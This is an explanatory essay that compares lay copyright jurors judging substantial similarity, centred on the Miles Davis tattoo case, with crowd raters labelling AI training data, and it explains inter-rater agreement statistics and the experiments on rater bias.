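# Lay people as judges of similarity, originality and harm: what jury research implies for crowd-labelled AI data

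## Fuzzy properties, lay raters and how agreement is measured

Companies that develop AI systems pay people, called annotators, to label data. The labels record, for example, which of two chatbot answers is better, whether a comment is harmful, or whether one text copies another. Developers use these labels to train and test models. Many annotators are crowd raters, people with no professional training in the matter whom companies recruit and pay online to label many items each. Hardly anyone disputes whether a photograph shows a dog, but originality, helpfulness and harm are harder to label because no definition settles every case, and two careful people can give the same item different labels. Researchers therefore measure how far raters agree, and often treat high agreement as a sign that the labels are good. Courts have longer experience with a similar difficulty, because jurors in US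 copyright trials are also lay judges and have to decide whether two works are "substantially similar".

Suppose a developer asks two raters whether a short story written by a language model copies a certain novel. Both works are about a lighthouse keeper's daughter who hides a shipwrecked man and then learns that he sank the ship. The story is set a century later, has different names and a different ending, and shares no sentence with the novel. One rater says yes, because the chain of events and the secret behind it match. The other says no, because any writer can use shipwrecks and guilty strangers and every sentence is new. Both raters read the texts carefully. They disagree about what "copies" covers, and the question does not define it. The developer could add a rule that plot counts as well as wording. That would settle this case, but the developer would still have to decide what to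 do with a story that has half the plot, or all of it told from the stranger's point of view.

### Open texture

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann described gaps like this in 1945 under the name "open texture". According to Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any fact about the world determines whether the word applies. Waismann used deliberately odd examples. Is an animal that looks like a cat still a cat if it grows to a gigantic size, or revives after death? Is a metal that passes every chemical test for gold still gold if it gives off a new sort of radiation? Waismann held that this differs from vagueness. People use "heap" and "pink" in a fluctuating way, which a more exact rule can fix, as when a group agrees to call a man tall from 1.835 metres upwards.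 No rule can remove open texture, because nobody can foresee every doubt that might arise.

Shapiro and Roberts add that open texture can become apparent when something speakers took for granted stops being true. "Mother" was rarely hard to apply while the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child. "Copying" may now be hard to apply for a similar reason. Speakers used to be able to assume that a writer either had or had not worked from the earlier book, but neither description is a good fit for a language model trained on that book among a great many other texts.

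The best-known example comes from law. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart considers a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly excludes an automobile, but it is unclear whether it excludes a bicycle, roller skates, a toy automobile or an aeroplane. Hart argued that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" and around it a "penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Deduction from the rule can't settle a case in the penumbra, so someone has to decide and take responsibility for the decision. Hart later adopted Waismann's term and applied it to everyday cases like the bicycle, which is far less strange than Waismann's cat. In this broad sense, a property is open-textured if it has clear cases but no definition settles its boundary in advance.

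The American legal theorist Lon Fuller doubted that even the core cases were settled. Schauer (2008) recounts his counterexample in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*: a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense of the word, yet few people would suppose that the council wrote its rule to keep out memorials. Labelling questions can raise the same problem. A page that matches the novel word for word seems clearly copied, but the story may quote it openly and name the book. Whether that should count as copying depends on what the developer wants the labels for, which a rater who sees only the question has to guess.

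Courts can narrow the penumbra by following precedent, a point that *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) takes from Hart and applies to rules for AI systems. Once one court has ruled on bicycles, the next can follow that ruling. A rater working alone has no earlier rulings to follow unless the developer supplies worked examples. According to the same paper, the problem gets much worse as rules move from concrete things such as vehicles to abstractions such as helpfulness. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) point out in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that "harmful" also has several distinct meanings, including physical, emotional and reputational harm, and that each has fuzzy edges. Raters can disagree about which kind of harm the question covers, or agree on that and still disagree about whether the item qualifies.

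### Similarity, derivation, originality and harm

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, which traces the idea back to Wittgenstein, criticises Waismann for failing to separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The distinction matters for labelling because raters may disagree when a property has an open boundary and no fact would settle the matter, or when they lack a fact that would settle it.

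To judge how similar two works are, a rater needs only the works themselves, but has to choose which aspects to compare and how much weight to give each. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project*, White and Peek (2025) paid members of the public to pick out telescope images that look alike. They discussed shape and texture with the raters beforehand, but still called the quality being judged "necessarily somewhat vague".

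One work derives from another if a person or system made it from the other. Two stories can closely resemble each other without either deriving from the other, because both go back to the same folk tale. A translation derives from a novel even though the two share hardly any words. The relevant evidence is provenance, meaning who made the work, from what, and with how much effort. A rater who sees only the two texts can only infer derivation from their similarity.

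A work's originality depends on everything that came before it, but a rater can compare it only with the works they know. Someone who has read two sea stories will find more sea stories original than someone who has read two hundred. Harm depends on a work's effects on people, so a rater can judge it without comparing the work with another. A story that copies nothing may still contain usable instructions for making a poison.

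The lighthouse story could be rated differently on each property. Its plot is similar to the novel's. It derives from the novel only if the book, or something based on it, helped to shape the model's output. It may be unoriginal even if it does not derive from the novel, since both could be built from stock parts. It is probably harmless. If the only question is "is this a copy?", one rater may answer about similarity and another about derivation. Any difference between their answers will then be recorded as a disagreement, even though they answered different questions.

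### How ratings train a chatbot

Many of these judgments enter AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, or give a single answer a score. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, so that it can score answers no person has rated. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions in this procedure: that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. If many annotators err in the same direction, the reward model learns to predict that error, and training pushes the chatbot towards it.

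### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Its defect is that two people who ignored the stories and tossed coins would still agree about half the time. Chance-corrected measures remove the agreement that the raters' label frequencies would produce by themselves. The most common one for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

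κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines Pe as the sum, over all labels, of the share of items one rater gave that label multiplied by the other rater's share. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on every item, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

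If two raters each call half of 200 stories copied and give the same label to 146 of them, they agree on 73%. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.46. If another pair each call only 10% of the stories copied and give the same label to 170, their agreement is higher, at 85%, but their kappa is lower. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.17.

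Counting the flagged stories helps explain the low figure. Each rater in the second pair flags 20 stories, but the two have only 5 flagged stories in common. If they flagged independently at those rates, they would have 2 in common on average. Nearly all of the 85% agreement comes from stories that neither rater flagged.

Statisticians still disagree about what to make of this. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes it as the "kappa paradox", and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds, from curves that vary how common one label is, that the effect becomes evident once that label passes about 60% of cases. Alternatives differ in how they estimate chance. Bennett's S treats every label as equally likely. Gwet's AC1 uses a chance term that, for two labels, is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of one label, so that it shrinks when the labels are lopsided. On the two examples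 they give:

| Measure | Labels split 50/50, 73% raw agreement | Labels split 90/10, 85% raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Bennett's S | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.46 | 0.82 |

The choice of measure makes no difference when the labels are balanced, but when they are unbalanced it determines whether the same answers look nearly worthless or very good. If the developer wants to find the rare copied stories, kappa is more useful, since the raters hardly ever found the same ones. If the aim is to estimate how often one rater's label would match the other's, the 85% figure does that directly. The kappa of 0.17 is also less precise than its two decimals suggest. With 200 stories, a rough 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.44, so these raters might be doing no better than chance.

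Fleiss' kappa measures agreement when more than two raters label each item. It starts with the share of rater pairs that match on each item. If four of five raters call a story copied, 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, so the item scores only 0.6 before any correction, despite the large majority. If the vote is three to two, only 4 pairs match. Fleiss' kappa then averages these shares over all items and corrects for chance as before, with chance agreement equal to the sum of the squares of each label's overall share.

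Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers can use it even when some raters have skipped some items, and they can choose how heavily to weight each disagreement. If they weight by squared distance on a harm scale from 0 to 100, a gap of 80 points counts 64 times as much as a gap of 10.

Agreement on continuous scores can also be measured with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) lists several versions of it, and the choice between them can matter. If one rater scores three stories 20, 40 and 60 and another scores them 30, 50 and 70, the version for consistency gives 1, because both raters order and space the stories identically. The version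 for absolute agreement gives 0.89, because the second rater's scores are always 10 points higher.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats kappa values above 0.6 as acceptable and values above 0.8 as strong agreement. James reports that such thresholds are not universally accepted, and that some researchers think fixed cut-offs are too rigid for subjective tasks. James also warns against comparing scores across different measures, and the table above supports this warning.

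### Averaging many raters

Developers often collect several labels for each item and use the average or the majority. The average can be much more reliable than any one rater. If r is the reliability of a single rater, in practice the typical correlation between two raters' scores, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters as

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula follows from treating each score as the sum of a part that all raters share and a personal error. The shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variance, and the error accounts for the other 1 − r. Averaging k scores leaves the shared part unchanged and, if the errors are independent, divides the error variance by k. The shared fraction of the average's variance is therefore r/(r + (1 − r)/k), which is the same formula rearranged.

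When r = 0.2, which is poor, the average of ten raters has a reliability of 2/2.8, or 0.71. With three raters it would be only 0.43, and reaching 0.90 would take 36. If the developer hired another ten raters from the same pool, the two sets of averages would correlate at about 0.71, though a single rater's reliability would still be 0.2. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) argues that for aggregated labels the reliability of the aggregate is the right thing to report, which here means 0.71 rather than 0.2.

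The formula holds only for raters who are interchangeable, equally reliable and equally correlated with one another. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to a panel of five AI judges from different providers and treats the result as an upper bound, because differences between kinds of judge do not shrink as random errors do.

### What "inconsistent" can mean

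People who call ratings inconsistent may mean that raters disagree with one another, that a rater answers the same question differently at different times, that one group of raters disagrees with another, or that all the raters are wrong in the same way. The last is hardly inconsistency in the usual sense, since the raters agree with each other. These problems are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies.

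Differences between individual raters are what kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation register. So far as the differences are random, more raters will help.

To check whether a rater is consistent, a developer has to show them the same item twice, and datasets seldom allow for this. Where repeated items were available, Ghafouri and colleagues found one annotator who scored an identical exchange, "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. These cases are extreme, but inconsistency within raters also limits agreement between them. If each rater's repeated scores correlate at 0.5, and their errors are independent, two raters' scores will not in general correlate above 0.5, even if both understand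 the question in the same way.

Groups can differ because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may rate consistently, so repeating items will not reveal the problem. A researcher has to look for items that two groups rate differently although their other ratings are alike, or ask raters what they took the word to mean. Averaging over the groups gives a score that reflects neither interpretation and depends on how many raters from each group the developer hired.

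Raters can also share a bias, an error that most of them make in the same direction. Suppose that 10% of the variation in single scores comes from real differences in the property, another 10% from an unrelated feature that sways all raters alike, and 80% from errors particular to each rater. Two raters' scores still correlate at 0.2, and the average of ten raters' scores still has a reliability of 0.71, but that average correlates with the property itself at only 0.60. With unlimited raters, the reliability would approach 1, but the correlation with the property would not rise above 0.71.

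Even inconsistency within raters may skew ratings in one direction, which would be a serious problem for anyone who expects such noise to cancel out. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators were not necessarily right. A person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale could explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve the reward model.

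### Agreement and validity

Agreement statistics bear on reliability, the degree to which a measurement would come out the same if somebody repeated it. Validity is the degree to which it measures the intended property. Low agreement limits validity, since mostly random labels cannot track anything well, but high agreement does not establish it. If all the raters judge copying by looking for shared names and phrases, they will agree almost perfectly, and all of them will miss the copying in a story that retells the novel scene by scene in different words. Clearer instructions can even reduce validity. A rule to mark a story as copied only if it shares a full sentence with the novel would bring kappa close to 1 by replacing the question with an easier one.

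Checking validity requires evidence from outside the ratings, which White and Peek partly had. On 3% of the screens in their project, the comparison images included the reference image itself, which was the right answer. Raters found it 96.3% of the time in the first phase, 90.8% in the second and 84.7% in the third, as the other images on the screen became more and more similar to it. The fall also reflects changes in the task. Raters marked every similar image in the first phase but chose only the most similar one in later phases, which also involved rotations. These questions are good at catching careless raters, but they only test whether raters can recognise an identical image. They can't be used to decide who is right about two different galaxies that look somewhat alike.

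How well labels can be checked against an outside standard depends on the property. Derivation can in principle be checked against drafts, training data and records of what a writer had read, even if the rater never sees them. Originality can be checked up to a point, since a well-read judge can produce the earlier work that a novice missed. Harm would have to be checked against what happens to people afterwards, which a developer usually cannot observe at the time of labelling. For similarity, the standard depends on what the developer wants the labels for. If the developer wants to know how ordinary readers will react, their reaction is the standard, and it makes little sense to say that they are all mistaken. But if the labels are meant to pick out a narrower kind of resemblance, such as resemblance in plot but not in genre, the same readers can agree with each other and be wrong.

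## The copyright jury and the Miles Davis tattoo case

US copyright law protects the way an author expresses an idea but not the idea itself, so any writer may tell of a lighthouse keeper's daughter who hides a shipwrecked man. The novelist in the earlier example could complain only if the story copied the novel's particular way of telling it, and only about the parts that were original to the novelist. Courts set a low threshold for originality. The statute does not say how much copying is too much, so courts have had to decide. Sprigman and Hedrick (2019), in *The Filtration Problem in Copyright's 'Substantial Similarity' Infringement Test*, list what a plaintiff must prove: ownership of a copyright, actual copying by the defendant, and enough copying of protected elements to make the two works "substantially similar". The last requirement depends on the line between idea and expression,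 and Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930 that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can".

### Arnstein v. Porter

The songwriter Ira Arnstein sued Cole Porter, accusing him of copying several songs. According to Cronin's commentary on a George Washington University website, Arnstein had been bringing music copyright suits in New York for about a decade. The trial court gave judgment for Porter without a trial. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, sent the case to a jury and separated two questions that many courts still use.

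The jury first had to decide whether Porter copied from Arnstein. Witnesses seldom see copying happen, so a plaintiff usually has to prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the earlier work and that the two works are alike. Access does not prove copying if the works have nothing in common, and without evidence of access, the similarities must be so striking that independent creation is not a plausible explanation. Experts may testify on this question and analyze the songs note by note. A trained musician might spot an odd sequence of notes that appears in both songs and hardly anywhere else, which would be good evidence of copying even if no ordinary listener noticed it.

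If Porter did copy, the jury then had to decide whether he took "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners" that it amounted to wrongful appropriation. For this question, the court ruled out dissection and expert opinion on whether the songs were alike. Its reason was largely economic. The law protects a composer's income from the songs rather than a reputation among musicians, and income from popular music depends on what the public likes.

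Arnstein lost before the jury. In December 1946 the Second Circuit affirmed, holding that the evidence of copying was open to dispute and that the judge had put the questions to the jury fairly. The two questions can have different answers. In the Second Circuit's *Heim v. Universal Pictures Co* (1946), the plaintiff lost for failing to prove copying, regardless of how similar the songs were.

### "Total concept and feel"

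The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, divides the question of unlawful appropriation further. Judge Anthony Johnstone explains how this came about in his concurring opinion in the court's tattoo case, *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026). In *Roth Greeting Cards* (1970), two companies sold cards with similar characters, phrases, lettering and layout. The trial court found no infringement because most of these elements were free for anyone to use. The appeals court reversed, holding that the combination was original and that the cards were the same "in total concept and feel".

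In *Krofft* (1977), the makers of the children's television show *H.R. Pufnstuf* sued McDonald's over Mayor McCheese, a character in its advertisements. The court introduced an "extrinsic" test for similarity of ideas and an "intrinsic" test for similarity of expression. The extrinsic test used listed criteria, such as subject matter and setting, and allowed expert testimony. The intrinsic test depended on how an ordinary reasonable person would respond without expert help. The characters differed in clothing, colours and mannerisms, but the court upheld the jury's finding of infringement because the advertisements had captured the feel of the whole show.

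A test for similarity of ideas fit poorly with a statute that does not protect ideas. Courts later began to compare theme and mood under the extrinsic test as well, which left less for the intrinsic test to cover. In *Shaw v. Lindheim* (1990), the court therefore redefined the two tests as objective and subjective analyses of expression, acknowledging that the intrinsic test had become "virtually devoid of analysis". A plaintiff still has to satisfy both tests.

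| Question in the Ninth Circuit | Who usually decides | Expert testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Did the defendant copy from the work? | Jury, if the parties dispute it | Allowed |
| Are the protected elements objectively similar? (extrinsic) | Judge, if the answer is clear; otherwise jury | Allowed |
| Would an ordinary person find the total concept and feel similar? (intrinsic) | Jury | Not allowed |

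Many cases never reach the intrinsic test. In *Top Gun and all that jazz*, Hong contrasts the tattoo case with *Yonay v. Paramount*, another Ninth Circuit decision from January 2026. The claim in *Yonay* failed before trial once the court had set aside the unprotected elements.

### The photograph, the tattoo and the verdict

Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis in 1989. In the photograph, Davis faces the camera against a black background, with a finger raised to pursed lips. Sedlik arranged Davis's fingers to suggest musical notes, adjusted his hair, and chose the clothes, jewellery, lighting and camera position.

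In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, offered a friend a free tattoo of Davis. The friend supplied Sedlik's photograph as the reference. Von Drachenberg traced it, used a stencil to transfer the tracing to the friend's arm, and shaded the portrait by hand with the photograph beside her. Her shop advertised the result on social media as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

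Sedlik sued, and the case went to trial in January 2024. The jurors examined the tattoo on the friend's arm. Von Drachenberg conceded that the main features were "very similar" to the photograph, but pointed out that she had added shading and texture to the face, changed the hair to give a sense of movement, and left out the black background and Sedlik's reflection in Davis's eyes. The judge told the jurors that copyright does not protect ideas or concepts, and instructed them to make a "holistic comparison" of the works' total concept and feel for the intrinsic test.

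The jury found that the tattoo, a preparatory sketch and four social media posts were not substantially similar to the photograph. Four other posts showed the photograph itself, so Von Drachenberg accepted that they were similar, but the jury found that they were fair use, which needs no permission. The jurors also mistakenly ruled on fair use for posts they had already found dissimilar, and the appeals court disregarded those answers.

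Everyone agreed that Von Drachenberg had worked from the photograph, but the jury's verdict on similarity is harder to interpret. The jurors may have reasoned that the tattoo shared only unprotected elements with the photograph, such as Davis's face. The trial judge assumed this when refusing to overturn the verdict. Or the jurors may have felt that a portrait on skin, without the photograph's dark background, gave a different impression from a studio photograph. Both explanations lead to the same answer on the verdict form. A rater's yes or no is similarly hard to interpret when the developer does not ask for reasons.

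### The appeal and the rehearing

On 2 January 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges affirmed the verdict. They held that they could not substitute their own impression for the jury's, and since Sedlik had to satisfy both tests, they did not need to consider the extrinsic one. Johnstone and Judge Kim McLane Wardlaw agreed that precedent required this result, but wrote that they would otherwise have found that the tattoo infringed.

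Wardlaw proposed abolishing the intrinsic test and concentrating on separating protected from unprotected elements. Wardlaw argued that "total concept and feel" conflicts with a statute that excludes concepts from protection, and that a work's feel may come from parts anyone may use. Johnstone mainly objected that the test gives jurors no legal standard and appeal judges nothing to review. The court has never reversed a verdict of no infringement under the intrinsic test. It has reversed verdicts of infringement, because defendants can appeal under the extrinsic test. Appeals can therefore correct only mistaken findings of infringement.

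The court then agreed to rehear the case en banc, before a larger group of its judges. It rarely does this, and took only 15 cases en banc in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test* (2026). The order of 9 June 2026 also vacated the January opinion, as Bloomberg Law's *Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win to Face Full 9th Circuit Review* (2026) reported, so that opinion is no longer binding. At the argument on 29 September, Sedlik's lawyers urged the judges to stop using the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

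### The case for lay judgment

The reasoning in *Arnstein* is that if a song earns money because the public enjoys it, and a second song gives the public the same enjoyment by copying it, the public's reaction is close to being the injury itself. Even if an expert shows that the two songs have different harmonic structures, the composer may still have lost money. This reasoning does not depend on lay listeners being good at analysing music.

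The Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, made a related argument on the rehearing in an amicus brief, a submission from an outsider to the case (*Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief*, 2026). The association supported neither side, and its members both bring and defend copyright claims. It argued that creators make works for real audiences, who experience them whole, and that comparing elements separately can miss what they achieve together. Tushnet's earlier *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors* (2024) also warned against a dissection that "misses the forest for the trees".

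One of the association's examples is *Pasillas v. McDonald's* (1991), which concerned two Halloween masks of the man in the moon. Both makers were free to use the idea, but one mask had a youthful, carefree face and the other a careworn, fatherly one. A list of individual features, such as noses and chins, might not convey that difference. Judges decided the case without a trial, so it is weak evidence for juries. It shows that an overall impression can be informative, but not that jurors form one better than judges do.

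The association also pointed out that the jurors in Sedlik's case had seen the actual tattoo, while the appeal judges had not. It accepted that the jury might have been wrong, and suggested replacing "total concept and feel" with "artistic effect" or "artistic impression". This would remove the conflict with the statute's wording, but would do less to help jurors work out which parts of the impression come from protected expression.

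### The case against

Sprigman and Hedrick illustrate why that is difficult with two blues songs in the same key with similar "walking" bass lines. Such bass lines are common in blues, so the similarity should not count. To discount it, jurors would have to know that it is common, pick it out from the rest of the music, and "un-hear" it when judging how similar the songs are. A judge can tell them which elements to ignore, but Sprigman and Hedrick doubt that instructions will always be enough. They expect the problem to be more manageable for texts, where a judge can tell jurors to disregard a stock character.

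Lemley (2010), in *Our Bizarre System for Proving Copyright Infringement*, argues that the rules of proof in *Arnstein* and *Krofft* are "exactly backwards". The rules allow experts to dissect the works when the question is whether the defendant copied, which Lemley thinks jurors could decide for themselves. They exclude expert testimony when jurors must decide whether the defendant copied protected material, which calls for careful analysis. Lemley prefers the approach in software cases, where courts filter out unprotected elements before comparing what remains.

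The tattoo case shows what a jury can miss when experts are excluded. *Brief of Tattoo Artists Ross C. Berg, Jonny Gomez, and Maxime Plesciabuchi* (2025) supported Sedlik. Johnstone quotes the artists' view that, to trained eyes, the change of medium explained every difference between the tattoo and the photograph. If they are right, the jurors may have mistaken some effects of working on skin for creative choices. Wardlaw worried that untrained observers might almost never find the same overall feel in works in different media. If so, jurors would share this bias, and a larger jury would not remove it.

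Critics disagree about which side the test favours. Lemley thinks that jurors who cannot separate out the unprotected elements will find infringement too readily. Johnstone thinks that the test favours defendants overall, since plaintiffs can seldom win without a trial and cannot effectively appeal a loss. The law professor Eric Goldman told Bloomberg Government that the test is "a dumpster fire", but that replacing it would probably make more plaintiffs lose. These views are partly compatible, because jurors may find infringement too readily when two songs share a stock bass line but be too reluctant to find it when a tattoo copies an image on paper. Critics of the test do not necessarily support Sedlik. In *Brief Amicus Curiae of Christopher Sprigman and Molly Van Houweling*, Sprigman and Van Houweling (2025) asked the court to uphold the verdict against him.

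Other scholars took part in the rehearing without backing either party. According to the IP Policy Institute's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026), they included Zahr Said, who wrote *Jury-Related Errors in Copyright*, and Bruce Boyden. The two filed a joint brief on 30 June.

### What courts do in practice

Arguments about the test often rest on a few famous cases. For *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test*, Asay (2022) coded a random sample of 1,005 opinions from 1978 to 2020, about a third of those available in the legal database Westlaw.

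The opinions depart considerably from the scheme in *Arnstein*. Courts usually treated actual copying as a question of access, seldom compared the works to decide it, and mostly ruled for the plaintiff on it. They relied on experts more often to decide whether the copying was unlawful than whether it had occurred, although *Arnstein* had excluded experts from the question of unlawfulness. No single method dominated the analysis of unlawful appropriation, and a typical opinion combined several. Plaintiffs won slightly less than half the time overall.

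Asay also found that defendants won overwhelmingly when courts discussed the limits of copyright, such as the exclusion of ideas, and that plaintiffs won about as often when courts did not. If attention to those limits caused the difference, a jury that judges only the overall feel would probably find infringement too often. But Asay acknowledges that courts may discuss the limits more when the defendant has a strong argument. The study is also based on what judges wrote, and jurors give no written reasons, so it cannot show whether jurors filter out unprotected elements or how often two juries would agree.

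### Definition or measurement

Johnstone quotes Boyden's observation that the intrinsic test is ostensibly about qualities that the works have whoever is looking, but that the answer depends on the observer's impressions. The role of those impressions can be understood in two ways, which lead to different views of when a jury is wrong.

On one view, lay reactions define substantial similarity, so two works are similar if their audience finds them so, and an expert who disagrees has not found an error. On the other view, lay reactions only measure similarity, and whether the tattoo took Sedlik's protected expression is a fact about the two images and the law, for which a juror's impression is evidence. Wardlaw takes the second view, arguing from the *Nimmer on Copyright* treatise that the law protects authors against theft and that an ordinary observer may not notice a theft.

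A jury can be wrong even if reactions define the property, because a few jurors may not react as the audience would. Some courts apply an intended-audience rule, under which the relevant observer is a member of the audience for whom the author made the work. In *Dawson v. Hinshaw Music* (1990), which concerned choral arrangements of a spiritual, another federal appeals court held that this might mean choir directors rather than the general public. *Krofft* concerned works for children, and the court considered their effect on young imaginations. The jurors were adults, so they could only estimate children's reactions, even if those reactions defined similarity.

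US law does not fit either view neatly. *Arnstein* treats the listeners' response as close to the injury itself, but the law counts that response only to the extent that protected expression causes it. Listeners ordinarily hear the blues song with its unprotected bass line, so jurors have no natural reaction to the protected part alone to report. They have to imagine one, and they can do that badly. The measurement view therefore seems to describe better what jurors do, even if the audience's response is what makes copying harmful.

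A developer who collects labels has to make the same choice, preferably before hiring anyone. Suppose 70 of 100 ordinary readers say the lighthouse story copies the novel, while five specialists in sea fiction all say the shared plot is stock material. If the developer wants to predict how many readers will regard the story as a knock-off, the answer is about 70%. In that case the developer should recruit people who resemble the story's likely readers and record all their answers, not just the majority's. If the label is meant to show whether the story took anything distinctive from the novel, the specialists may well be right. The developer could then show the ordinary readers several older stories with the same plot and see whether they change their answers.

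The choice can differ from item to item within a single dataset. A developer who uses one "harmful" label for both insults and instructions for making poison may need the audience's view of the insults, because whether a comment is insulting depends at least partly on how the people it addresses take it. The developer may need a chemist to judge whether the instructions would produce a working poison, since that does not depend on anyone's reaction.

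## How background facts change ratings of similar images

The jurors in the tattoo case knew that Von Drachenberg had traced Sedlik's photograph. Before comparing two works, a copyright jury may also hear how long the plaintiff worked on the original, how the defendant behaved, and whether the plaintiff's sales fell. Jurors are supposed to set this aside and compare only the works. To test whether people can do that, researchers have shown participants the same images with different accounts of where the images came from. Most participants were recruited through online platforms for paid tasks, so the experiments are also evidence about crowd raters.

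### Images described as copies

Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan ran two experiments for *Judging Similarity* (2014) on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In Study 1, 152 people each earned a dollar for rating eight pairs of images on a scale from 1 (least similar) to 7 (most similar), which took about five minutes. The researchers told them to base their answers "entirely on a comparison of the works themselves" and to consider each work as a whole.

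Before rating the images, raters were randomly assigned to read either that the maker of the second work had not known about the first or that the maker had copied from it. Those who read about copying gave an average rating of 4.61, compared with 4.28 for the others (p = .009; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one experiment in a hundred).

| Image pair | Told "independent" | Told "copied" | Gap |
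|---|---|---|---|
| American Gothic | 4.84 | 4.83 | −0.01 |
| Father | 4.69 | 5.03 | 0.34 |
| Accordion | 4.10 | 4.43 | 0.33 |
| Pen Grid | 4.45 | 4.71 | 0.26 |
| New Yorker | 3.64 | 3.85 | 0.21 |
| Rug 1 | 3.92 | 4.15 | 0.23 |
| Rug 2 | 4.08 | 4.65 | 0.57 |
| Rug 3 | 3.51 | 4.20 | 0.69 |

The columns average 4.15 and 4.48, slightly below the overall means in the article, but the gap is the same. Ratings rose for seven of the eight pairs, though only Rug 2 and Rug 3 showed a significant difference on their own. Without those two, the average gap is about 0.23 and the evidence is weaker (p = .068). It is unclear why their ratings changed so much. Rugs have many small elements to compare, which might leave more room for suggestion, but Rug 1's ratings changed no more than those of the other pictures. A developer could not correct for such an effect by subtracting the same amount from every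 item's rating.

Study 1 also had no group that rated the images without being told about their origin. Balganesh and colleagues say that knowledge of copying raised ratings, but telling raters that the second maker had never seen the first work could equally have lowered them. If both happened, the gap between raters told about copying and raters told nothing would be smaller than 0.33.

### Effort and lost sales

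In Study 2, 493 people each rated one pair of photographs on a scale from 1 to 10. All read that the second photograph was a copy, and that a copier whose work was substantially similar might have to pay damages or stop copying. 352 of them also read how long the original photographer had spent designing and setting up the shot. The average rating was 6.71 among those who read "about ten minutes" and 7.21 among those who read "about two months" (p = .030). In the two-month group, 28.7% gave a 9 or 10 and 17.4% gave 5 or less, compared with 20.1% and 25.9% in the ten-minute group.

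Effort should make no difference in law, because the US Supreme Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, on which copyright rewards hard work, in *Feist* (1991). Balganesh and colleagues suggest that jurors may still apply the theory when they judge similarity, probably without noticing.

The other 141 participants read either that sales of the original had fallen by over 60% since the copy came out, or that sales had not changed. The two groups' ratings hardly differed (p = .970), but with only about 70 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

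The groups were unequal in size because the researchers dropped the sales question after a first set of results and recruited more people for the question about effort. This makes the result on effort weaker evidence than p = .030 would normally be. The usual calculation is based on a sample size fixed in advance, and adding participants after looking at the data makes a false positive more likely.

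### Attention or moral judgment

Balganesh and colleagues propose two explanations, attention and moral motivation. A person who hears that one image is a copy expects the two to be alike, so they look for matching features, find them, and pay less attention to the differences. A person who dislikes copying may also want the copier to face consequences, and so may lean towards judging the images similar.

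Study 1 cannot separate these explanations, because both predict higher ratings in the group that read about copying. Its participants read nothing about legal consequences, which makes the attention explanation more plausible, but some may have assumed that a higher rating would count against the copier. A third possible explanation is that raters took the sentence about copying as a hint. People paid to follow instructions may reasonably wonder why a researcher would mention a fact they are supposed to ignore.

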